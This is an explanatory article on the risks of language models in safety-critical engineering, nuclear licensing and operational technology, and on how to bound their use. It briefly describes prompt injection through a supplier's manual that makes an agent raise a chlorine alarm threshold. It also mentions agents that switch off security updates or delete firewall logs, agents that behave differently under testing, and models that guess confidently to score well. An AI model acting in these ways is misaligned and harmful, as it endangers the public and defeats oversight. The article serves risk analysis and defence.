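# Security risks of large language models in high-stakes technical work, and the case for bounding their use

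## Language models in technical work: terms and kinds of use

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in response to a request. Such programs became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people still use them mainly to chat. Engineers and plant operators have since begun using them to draft safety documents, sort defect reports, write code and operate software tools, sometimes in places where a wrong output can injure people, stop an essential service or let an attacker in. People disagree about how tightly to limit models in such places.

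In a hypothetical example, a treatment plant supplies drinking water to a town. Automatic controllers run its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing equipment, and a small crew of technicians maintains them. The owner gives the crew a maintenance assistant, which is a language model with access to the equipment manuals and repair records. A technician might type a question about the maximum operating pressure of dosing pump 3, and the assistant answers in a sentence. The correct figure is 7 bar.

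### How a model produces text

The assistant writes its answer one piece at a time. Engineers call the pieces tokens; a token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step in detail. The model takes in all the text so far, which includes its instructions, the question, any documents that came with it and whatever part of the answer already exists. From this it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

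$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. The whole step repeats until the answer is complete.

The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate (look up the order) has a probability of 0.64 and the runner-up (escalate the case) has 0.20. The top candidate's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at a temperature of 2.

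Many decoders choose tokens at random according to these probabilities, which is the main reason the same question can get different answers. In the example at temperature 1, about one run in five would escalate a case that most runs would look up. Each chosen token becomes part of the text used to choose the next one, so an early difference affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, but this does not guarantee identical answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on which other requests the computer is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can change which one scores higher.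 A technician who gets the right pressure limit on Monday is therefore not guaranteed to get it again on Tuesday. Even a repeatable answer may be wrong, since a model could answer "10 bar" every time regardless of the correct limit.

### Why fluent text can be false

The procedure above does not check the answer against the actual pump. DNV's *Safe, responsible and effective use of LLMs*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial plant, explains that models write well whether or not they are correct because most sentences in the training text are grammatical, which makes grammar and style strong patterns that models learn thoroughly. "Do not exceed 10 bar" is as grammatical as "Do not exceed 7 bar", whichever limit is correct for the pump. A plausible but false statement or datum from a model is usually called a hallucination.

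In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The paper's explanation has two parts, one for each of the two stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this fitting produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The proof links writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share that this rule sorts wrongly (the letters stand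 for "is it valid"). The share of false statements in the model's own writing then obeys

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements available, and $\delta$ is a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. The fraction is small too whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as a birthday does with its 364 wrong dates. What remains is a floor: the model writes falsehoods at roughly twice the rate at which the sorting fails, or more.

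Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they do get isolated facts wrong, because those follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. Much engineering data is more like the birthdays. For example, the pressure limit of one pump variant may appear in only one manual in the training text, if it appears there at all.

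Developers use the second stage, post-training, to remove such errors, and they partly succeed. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors persist because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so developers who select models for high scores also select for guessing. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for expressing doubt. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. For a 90% threshold, the penalty is nine points.

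In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measured this conflict. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tested a simple safeguard, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. The share of right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so anyone ranking models by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it.

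Hallucination is not a fixed property of the technology, however. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its research, OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain. Recent results support this. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right, which include those it refused or partly answered. A model that got 60 questions in 100 right and had a 4% rate would give one or two wrong answers and would decline, or only partly answer, the other 38 or so. That is much better for a technician working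 at a pump than 40 confident guesses.

Giving the assistant the manual to read also helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that search reduces hallucination, but models are still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing. A model can also contradict text in its prompt. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while a related model that reasons in steps counts the letters correctly.

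### High stakes, safety and security

The harm a false answer can do depends on how it is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A *high-stakes technical setting* is work in which a wrong output can cause serious physical, operational or security harm and in which checking the output takes expertise. A wrong date in the plant's staff newsletter doesn't meet the first condition, because it harms nobody. A missing bracket in a controller program could do harm, but it doesn't meet the second, because the software that translates the program for the machine rejects it at once, without an expert having to find it. The wrong limit for pump 3 meets both conditions, because it can burst a chlorine line and only someone who knows the pump or checks the manual will notice the mistake.

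The computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as those at a waterworks or a power station, are called *operational technology*. In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, and seven partner agencies distinguish functional safety from security. *Functional safety* is the protection of people and property from physical harm caused by a malfunctioning system. *Security* is the protection of systems and data from unauthorized access, disclosure, alteration or disruption, whether deliberate or accidental.

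Functional safety and security can fail separately or together, as three invented incidents at the water plant show. In the first, the assistant drafts a maintenance procedure and leaves out the step of releasing the pressure before opening the dosing line. A technician follows it and suffers chemical burns. Functional safety has failed but security is intact, because nobody saw or changed anything without permission. In the second, a thief copies the plant's network diagrams and control logic from the assistant's document store. The water stays clean and nobody is hurt, but security has failed, because an outsider now holds the kind of engineering data that the agencies rank among the most valuable to an attacker. In the third, a failure of security causes a failure of functional safety. An intruder changes the maximum chlorine dose in the records that the assistant reads, an operator acts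 on the assistant's advice, and people in the town fall ill.

### Uses in order of authority

The damage a wrong output can do also depends on what the plant lets the assistant do with it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a progression from a model that only chats, to one that retrieves documents, to one that takes actions. DNV's catalogue of uses is more detailed and extends further, including plain-language interfaces to industrial control systems. Together, the two sources suggest an order of six uses, from least authority to most.

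| Use | What the assistant does at the water plant | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Brings up the manual page for dosing pump 3 | The technician reads the original page |
| Drafting | Writes a first version of the pump's maintenance procedure | An engineer reviews and signs it |
| Advising an operator | Recommends switching to the standby pump during an alarm | The operator's judgement, with the alarm sounding |
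| Writing code | Writes the program that starts and stops the pump | Review and tests before engineers install it |
| Acting through tools | Opens work orders, buys parts, edits alarm settings | The permissions the plant has given it |
| Controlling equipment | Sets the chlorine dose | Separate protective devices, such as a fixed limit on the dosing pump |

Risk rises unevenly across these uses. Finding a document is mostly harmless, but the assistant can bring up the page for last year's version of the pump. Advice reads much like a draft, but leaves much less time for checking. This matters because people tend to check a machine's output too little, a habit known as automation bias. A model controls no equipment while it writes code, but once engineers install the program, it runs day and night without anyone reading its decisions.

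The biggest step is giving a model tools, which makes it an *agent* that can take actions as well as write answers. As Rescorla explains, a wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with descriptions. If the model's output names a tool, the wrapper runs it, possibly without telling the user, and feeds the result back. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary answer. Giving the agent a new power only requires adding a tool to the list. The randomness of token choice now has physical or financial consequences because, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, a small difference in the text can become a different action, and the result of that action shapes the next one. Two runs on the same fault report might diverge at a single token, after which one opens a work order and the other edits an alarm setting.

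Language models still rarely control equipment directly. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models, a narrower kind of AI that learns from sensor readings, run close to the machinery and flag early signs of a fault. Language models typically run on the business network and may work on data exported from the plant.

Giving a model more authority reliably removes chances for a person to step in, but it does not necessarily mean more risk. A flawed procedure that crews at forty plants follow for ten years may do far more harm than an agent that can only order gaskets.

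### Mistakes and attacks

Rescorla notes that specialists conventionally use "AI safety" for misbehaviour on innocent input and "AI security" for misbehaviour on malicious input. These terms classify problems by cause, while functional safety and security, as defined above, classify them by what is harmed, so the two classifications can differ. For example, if someone at the plant asks the agent to send a contractor the drawings for pump 3 and the agent attaches the whole network diagram, an innocent request has caused a security breach. If an attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's manual, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent follows it and raises the threshold of the chlorine alarm, the attack has created a physical danger.

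An operator can try to estimate how often an assistant makes mistakes on ordinary requests, but that rate doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who looks for an input that makes the assistant fail and then uses it. An assistant that errs once in ten thousand ordinary questions might err every time on that input.

Opinion on how to handle these risks falls into three camps. Advocates of exclusion would keep models out of safety work, because the errors are plausible and nobody can yet show that they are rare enough. Advocates of enforced limits would allow models in but restrict their tasks, data, authority and accepted outputs by means outside the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC broadly share this approach when they advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. Advocates of wide use would deploy models across technical work, compare the results with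 those of existing practice, and restrict only the uses that compare poorly.

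## The case for keeping language models out of safety work

The most developed argument for exclusion comes from nuclear power. AI companies want new reactors to power their data centres, and every reactor needs a licence to operate. In a 2024 proposal, Microsoft called licensing the biggest bottleneck for new projects and offered language models to help draft the documents. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, is working with Microsoft on the same idea, and the reactor company Westinghouse has built its own model for licensing support.

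Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, oppose these projects in *Fission for Algorithms*, published in November 2025 by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Building on their analysis, the institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. This goes further than the allied cyber agencies' advice against letting models make safety decisions, because it would also stop a model from drafting a page for an engineer to correct and sign. The British nuclear regulator instead commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study of how regulation could safely allow AI, which includes safety cases among the documents that models might write.

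### What a licence application and a safety case are for

A nuclear operator needs the regulator's permission for the site and design, for construction, for operation and eventually for dismantling the plant. Each time, it must show that it knows what could go wrong, how likely that is, what would follow, and which measures keep the risk low enough. American operators set this out in a safety analysis report, and British operators in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

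The water plant's chlorine dosing could have a small safety case. The top claim would be that the equipment cannot put a harmful dose into the supply. Engineers would divide this into claims about separate hazards, such as a pump that sticks on, a sensor that reads too low or an operator who types an extra zero. They would support each claim with evidence, such as test results for the fixed limit on the pump. A good reviewer would then look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail even though each piece looks sound. For example, if the pump's controller and the device that limits the dose share a power supply, one fault could disable both.

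Guerra and Khlaaf's main complaint is that the companies selling AI tools treat licensing as paperwork. They argue that the documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a hazard understand and control it. An operator that submitted a flawless document without understanding its own plant would miss that purpose. British rules explicitly require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their sites.

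### Accuracy and the spread of small errors

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that models make too many mistakes for work this exacting. Their main figure is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. They contrast this with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems and add that newer models hallucinate more than older ones.

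Those scores are two years old. Two newer models reached 68% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test. That test uses different questions, so the results don't show exactly how much models have improved, but a 4% rate is hard to reconcile with a claim that hallucination is getting worse. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite OpenAI as conceding that hallucinations are unavoidable, but OpenAI's position is that a model can always decline to answer.

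The comparison was doubtful even when the scores were new. SimpleQA measures what a model can recall, but a drafting tool can work from the plant's own documents. Also, 99% reliability refers to how often equipment works when needed, which is a different quantity from the share of quiz questions a model gets right.

The part of the accuracy argument that survives concerns length. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Suppose that a document makes 1,000 factual statements and that each has, independently, a 1% chance of being wrong. The document will contain ten errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is

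$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand still leaves one error on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. A model can therefore be very accurate by the standards of a quiz and still produce a flawed safety document nearly every time. Human authors make mistakes too, of course. The useful comparison is between the errors that remain after review when people write the draft and when a model does, and Guerra and Khlaaf don't offer one.

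They argue instead that a single error may be enough, because even the smallest mistake in licensing can have cascading and catastrophic consequences. For example, engineers take the highest expected river temperature from the site description and use it to size the emergency cooling. The accident analysis assumes that the cooling works, and the evacuation plan relies on the accident analysis. If the temperature is wrong, the cooling design, the accident analysis and the evacuation plan are all wrong, but they still look consistent with each other.

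Most small errors will not cascade in this way, partly because reactor designers expect mistakes. Under the principle of defence in depth, they put several barriers between the radioactive material and the public, so that the failure of one barrier does not cause a disaster by itself. The most dangerous errors weaken several barriers at once. At Fukushima, a loss of power led to catastrophic failures in several reactor units. A mistake in a document can have a similar effect. If it understates the highest possible flood, engineers may place every backup generator too low. The cascade argument is therefore persuasive for flood levels, dose limits and other figures that many later analyses use, but weak for text that has little bearing on safety, such as a description of the car park.

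### Users who cannot judge the output

Microsoft's proposal included sample requests to a model, and Guerra and Khlaaf single out two of them. In one, the user uploads a diagram of an intake well from a nuclear plant's renewal application and asks the model to describe it. In the other, the user shows the model a simple table of permits and authorisation steps and asks for a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that the imagined user doesn't understand basic nuclear information, and so couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. They point out that such a person wouldn't be allowed to do licensing work, for which the industry requires a "suitably qualified and experienced person".

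That requirement weakens their objection, though, because if operators follow it, the people using the tool will be qualified, even if a sales demonstration suggests otherwise. An expert may also ask a model to describe a diagram for routine reasons, such as writing a caption.

The Pennsylvania request is more troubling because the permits a project needs depend on its site, state and design. A model that adapts an old table can easily produce one that looks right, with the correct columns and plausible agencies, but omits a permit that only the new site requires. Even an experienced engineer could miss the omission if they had never worked in Pennsylvania. Microsoft also suggested that its approach would extend to other countries' regulations wherever training data exists. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that this treats licensing as only a matter of formats and language, and that having data does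 not guarantee a reliable result.

### Nuclear data and weapons

A model cannot draft an application for a particular reactor without information about it. According to Microsoft's proposal, the system would need real-time and project-specific data as well as past licensing records. Guerra and Khlaaf object that sharing such data would give nuclear know-how to companies with no experience in classifying or guarding it. Some of the knowledge used for nuclear power can also be used for nuclear weapons, so governments control its export and the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states to keep civil programmes peaceful.

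Guerra and Khlaaf describe several ways the information could escape. The AI company might store it on its own cloud computers. If developers train a model on it, outsiders might recover parts of it by studying the model's answers. Attackers might craft inputs that get around the model's restrictions. Someone who wanted to cause an accident could also tamper with the model or its data so that the drafts make an unsafe plant look safe.

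The extent of these dangers depends on how an operator installs the tool. A model can look up documents in a closed library without being trained on them, which removes the risk that someone could extract them from a trained model. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tried such a tool inside a US government cloud, though this restricted them to GPT-4o, by then an old model. A closed library does not prevent tampering, since a false document inside it misleads the model just as well.

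The information also varies in how dangerous it is. Details of uranium enrichment could help a state build a bomb, while a drawing of a cooling-water intake could not, though a saboteur might want it. Any outside company that stores a plant's engineering files creates much of the same exposure, whether or not it offers a language model. The proliferation concern is a good reason to control where sensitive data goes and to keep some of it away from commercial models. It doesn't rule out using a model on the operator's own isolated computers to draft a maintenance chapter.

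### What NASA found

Guerra and Khlaaf draw on a study by two NASA researchers who examined whether the enthusiasm for AI in safety certification had any scientific basis. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models on assurance arguments, the reasoning in a safety case. Seven proposed that models write all or part of an argument, six that models suggest defeaters, and four that models translate arguments into a formal notation for analysis, with some works proposing more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described any test of whether the idea worked.

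In four of the works, researchers quizzed a model on the subject. One team asked how many elements a standard notation for safety arguments has, and whether one element can have several others beneath it. Graydon and Lehman were unimpressed because the answers are in manuals on the internet. Someone can also know every symbol in the notation without knowing whether an aircraft is safe.

Six works checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, researchers gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and asked for defeaters. Human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the defeaters on the existing list. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in tests of this kind came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have repeated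 what it had read. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked most of what real aviation standards demand. One could add that finding over half of the defeaters is a poor result if the collider's operators need all of them.

Other studies compared models or prompting methods by how closely their output matched a human-written example. This can show which tool is best, but not whether it is good enough. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that the tools' abilities extend to full safety arguments in any field. They also saw good reasons to think that such tools might reduce safety or fail to save money, and classed them as experimental.

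They found that the evidence was missing, not that the models had failed, but they did offer a reason to expect failure. In their view, language models reproduce patterns from their training text regardless of whether they are true, and should therefore do worst on unusual cases. As a small illustration, they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, and the AI summary explained the importance of masks, gloves and full body suits.

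Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can't be trusted* reproduces a more elaborate example from the study, about a Lotus sports car that can travel under water. A human engineer would see at once that the usual standards for keeping water out of a car might not apply. Graydon and Lehman expected a model trained on ordinary car safety arguments to miss this, because it does not reason from principles. That expectation is now the weakest part of their case, because models have become much better at reasoning since March 2025. A current model may well notice that a submersible car is odd, but none of the tests in the survey could have shown whether it would notice every such oddity in a 500-page safety case.

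The same article quotes their reply to the suggestion that organisations use the tools and see what happens, which is roughly what advocates of wide use propose. Organisations can experiment most safely where failure does little harm. But they also tend to monitor such work less rigorously, so the safest experiments produce the least reliable lessons. One way around the problem is a parallel trial, in which engineers do critical work as usual while a model drafts the same document, and nobody relies on the draft. The trial would reveal a good deal about the model's errors, but much less about how engineers behave once they rely on it.

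### Whether reviewing can replace writing

One of Guerra and Khlaaf's arguments would still apply even if a model never made a mistake. If people come to understand a plant by working out why it is safe, then staff at an operator that hands this work to a model may understand the plant less well, even if the resulting document is correct.

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026), who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, argues that producing safety documents is valuable because it teaches engineers things about the system that they did not know. These documents include lists of hazards and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Some of their contents are questionable, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree. How much engineers learn depends on how they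 do the work, which nobody can judge from the finished document.

Suppose an engineer at a water plant is writing the safety case for chlorine dosing. To find out what happens if the power fails, she checks the electrical cabinet and discovers that the controller and the dose limiter share a power supply. A language model might find the same fact in the wiring diagrams and produce an identical document for the regulator. But when the engineer does the work, someone at the plant has seen the cabinet and will probably remember the shared supply when it trips.

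Advocates of drafting tools can answer that an expert still reviews the text. An engineer who traces every claim back to a drawing, and challenges those that look weak, may learn as much as the author would have. Writing a safety case does not guarantee understanding it, since a hurried engineer can copy last year's and change the date.

Still, an author has to search the plant for hazards, while a reviewer starts with a list of hazards and has to decide whether it is right, which makes a wrong entry easier to catch than a missing one. A fluent draft also invites the automation bias described earlier. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising a model differs from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They fear that automation will make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip.

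They also question whether a model saves much effort if the thinking is the hard part and the model only takes over some of the typing. Guerra and Khlaaf predict that a sufficiently careful review would take longer than writing the document unaided. They cite an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The experts who assessed Sinha Roy and colleagues' nuclear draft instead expected a model to save about half the effort. Their estimate covers one chapter, a general description of the plant with an overview of the safety case, so much of the saving may come from looking things up and writing them down. In a hazard analysis, the same saving could mean that engineers had stopped doing some of the thinking, and the number of hours saved would not show whether they had.

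The argument from understanding weighs most heavily against letting a model produce the first list of hazards or decide which accidents to analyse. It has little force against using a model to format references or fill in a site description from approved records. It also does not count against using a model to critique a safety argument after engineers have written it themselves. A talk at the Software Certification Consortium (2025) proposed a similar use, cheap analysis of informal safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman would want to know whether a model used this way does better than a printed checklist of common defeaters. Alexander advises great caution about using models in the analysis itself, but does not rule it out.

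To test the central claim, one group of engineers could write a safety analysis while another reviewed a model's draft for the same plant. Both groups would then diagnose faults that neither document mentions. If the reviewers did as well as the writers, operators could let models write far more of a safety case without losing the understanding that licensing exists to produce. In 2025, Graydon and Lehman called for experiments of this kind on human performance. Without them, an operator that switches to reviewing drafts has to guess how much its engineers will still know.

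## The case for using models within enforced limits

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes a method that could approve some uses of AI and reject others. Khlaaf published it two years before co-writing the case against language models in nuclear licensing. The method starts from the fact that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. The same model can write a wedding speech or a chlorine-dosing procedure. Anyone assessing its risk has to list the ways it could do harm, but without a stated use that list never ends, and Khlaaf calls the task "intractable".

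She compares it with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every journey, and she sees no reason to attempt the equivalent for AI. On this view, we can't answer whether a model is safe in general, but we might be able to answer whether it is safe enough to find manual pages for technicians who will read them.

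### The operational design domain

Khlaaf borrows the concept of an *operational design domain* from driverless cars to specify how a system will be used. The domain is the stated conditions under which developers have designed the system to work and shown that it does. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its domain might include only highways in clear weather.

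For AI in general, Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these categories, then rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A model with several uses needs a separate assessment for each.

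One entry for the water plant might cover a technician who asks for the pressure limit of pump 3 while the document store still holds last year's manual. The assistant answers "10 bar", the technician relies on it and a chlorine line bursts. Somebody could die, so the severity is 1. If the assessors expect this to happen occasionally, the rating is 1C. They require the plant to remove old manuals and show the relevant page beside every figure. They then rate the hazard again, perhaps as 1D, where D means "remote", and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

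The letters are largely guesses, though. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate likelihood, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Her method helps assessors find the mix-up over manuals, but they can't use it to estimate whether one will happen every year or every century.

Enforced limits make the error rate less important. If the assistant has no connection to the dosing controller, it can't change the chlorine dose however often it errs, so the plant has capped one kind of harm without having to measure that rate. This is a good reason to prefer limits while error rates remain uncertain. It applies much better to the assistant's actions than to its advice, because a technician who believes a false pressure limit will apply it to the pump.

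The comparison with driving is also imperfect. A car's software can work out from its position whether it is on a highway, but no similar signal shows when a conversation has left its permitted subject. A conversation can drift from finding the manual for pump 3 to overriding its alarm through a series of reasonable questions. Because the model may not follow an instruction to stay on the subject, limits have to be enforced outside it, for example by restricting which documents the assistant can open or which commands its account can issue.

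Khlaaf wants human oversight defined with the same precision. Companies often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without explaining what that person is supposed to do, and the classification of roles she adopts includes "warm body". A limit that depends on human approval should therefore state who approves, what they check and which document they check it against.

### How Waymo's domain grew and shrank

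Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its driving system is not a language model, but the company has more experience than almost anyone in operating AI within a stated domain. It started on city streets and added freeways later. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026). In a September 2026 column for the American Nuclear Society, Craig Piercy singled out an advertisement in which Waymo promoted its careful rollout.

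On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

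The injury figure is impressive, but it is an average over 270 million miles, very few of them on closed freeways, so it is weak evidence of how the cars perform there. A domain described only as "freeways" included a situation the cars could not handle. Dividing the domain into parts also helped, because Waymo could withdraw from freeways without stopping half a million weekly rides elsewhere.

A water plant can copy this structure but not the evidence that supports it. Waymo can count crashes and miles, and it has many of both. A crew of six technicians might ask their assistant 10,000 questions a year, and nobody would automatically learn which answers were wrong.

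### Limits for plants and waterworks

The December 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners applies a similar idea to industrial sites. It uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into levels. At the water plant, the chlorine sensor and the pump are at level 0, the controller that runs the pump is at level 1, the operator's screen is at level 2, and the site-wide record of readings is at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where staff handle purchasing, planning and email.

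The agencies place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This describes typical use and doesn't prohibit anything. The division is still sound, because controllers often have to respond within strict time limits that an AI system may not meet, and a language model's reasoning is hard to audit after an accident.

The agencies are firmer about decisions. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. That wording does not cover a tired operator who switches to the standby pump because the assistant recommended it, since the operator formally made the decision. The agencies partly address this by advising plants to put recommendations through their existing process for approving changes.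 That process works for next month's maintenance plan but is too slow for an operator facing a live alarm.

Their advice on data is easier to enforce. A plant should push data from its control network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access to the network. For example, a one-way link could copy the pump readings to the business network every minute. An attacker who took over the AI system could then see the readings but couldn't use the link to send a command to the pump. The copied data still needs protection from theft.

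CISA and ASD's ACSC also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual work, with thresholds that trigger it. Staff must still be able to operate the fallback, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose manual skills. They suggest training crews to check the AI's outputs by other means, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

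Choosing a threshold requires comparing false alarms with the number of real faults, as the agencies point out. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 repair records a month, of which five describe a real dosing fault. If it flags all five and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the crew receives about 25 warnings, 20 of them false. The crew may learn to ignore the tool even though it classified 98% of the records correctly.

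Before any of this, owners should ask whether they need AI at all. The agencies give the example of an invented company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company first writes down its requirements, including that false alarms be rare and that network traffic stay under a cap. It will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs fall by 15%. A plant that starts this way has already written much of its operational design domain.

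### Limits for agents

Agents need tighter limits because they take actions. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which groups the risks into five classes.

*Privilege risks* come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, a company lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains all those permissions, and the logs look normal because they record a trusted agent's actions. *Design and configuration risks* come from how engineers assemble the system. For example, they may set a permission check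 to run only at start-up.

*Behaviour risks* arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents and tools. For example, one agent may treat another's hallucination as fact and pass it on. There is an *accountability risk* if several agents contribute to a wrong payment, because the logs may not show which of them caused it.

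The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They recommend least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Organisations should then add access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

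ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Reversibility is a useful test because it doesn't require anyone to predict how often the agent will fail. A technician can cancel a mistaken work order but can't retrieve chlorine that has already reached the town. In the agencies' example, an agent that installs security patches is also asked to tidy up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because it has permission to, and may destroy evidence of an intrusion. The agencies recommend holding any such request until a person approves it.

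An action can also become irreversible. If the agent opens a work order for the wrong pump, staff can cancel it until the technician starts work.

A more serious problem with the plan for widening access is that the agencies rely on evaluation to show when an agent can be given more freedom, but report that agents may behave differently during tests. They describe current tests as so sensitive to small changes, and so far from real conditions, that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". For now, most of the protection therefore has to come from restricting agents to low-risk tasks.

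### Bounded use in American nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have adopted this approach surprisingly quickly. In 2026, they were offered AI tools for nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States and accepted them for most, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One supplier, Nuclearn, has more than 65 American partners. Another, Atomic Canyon, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August.

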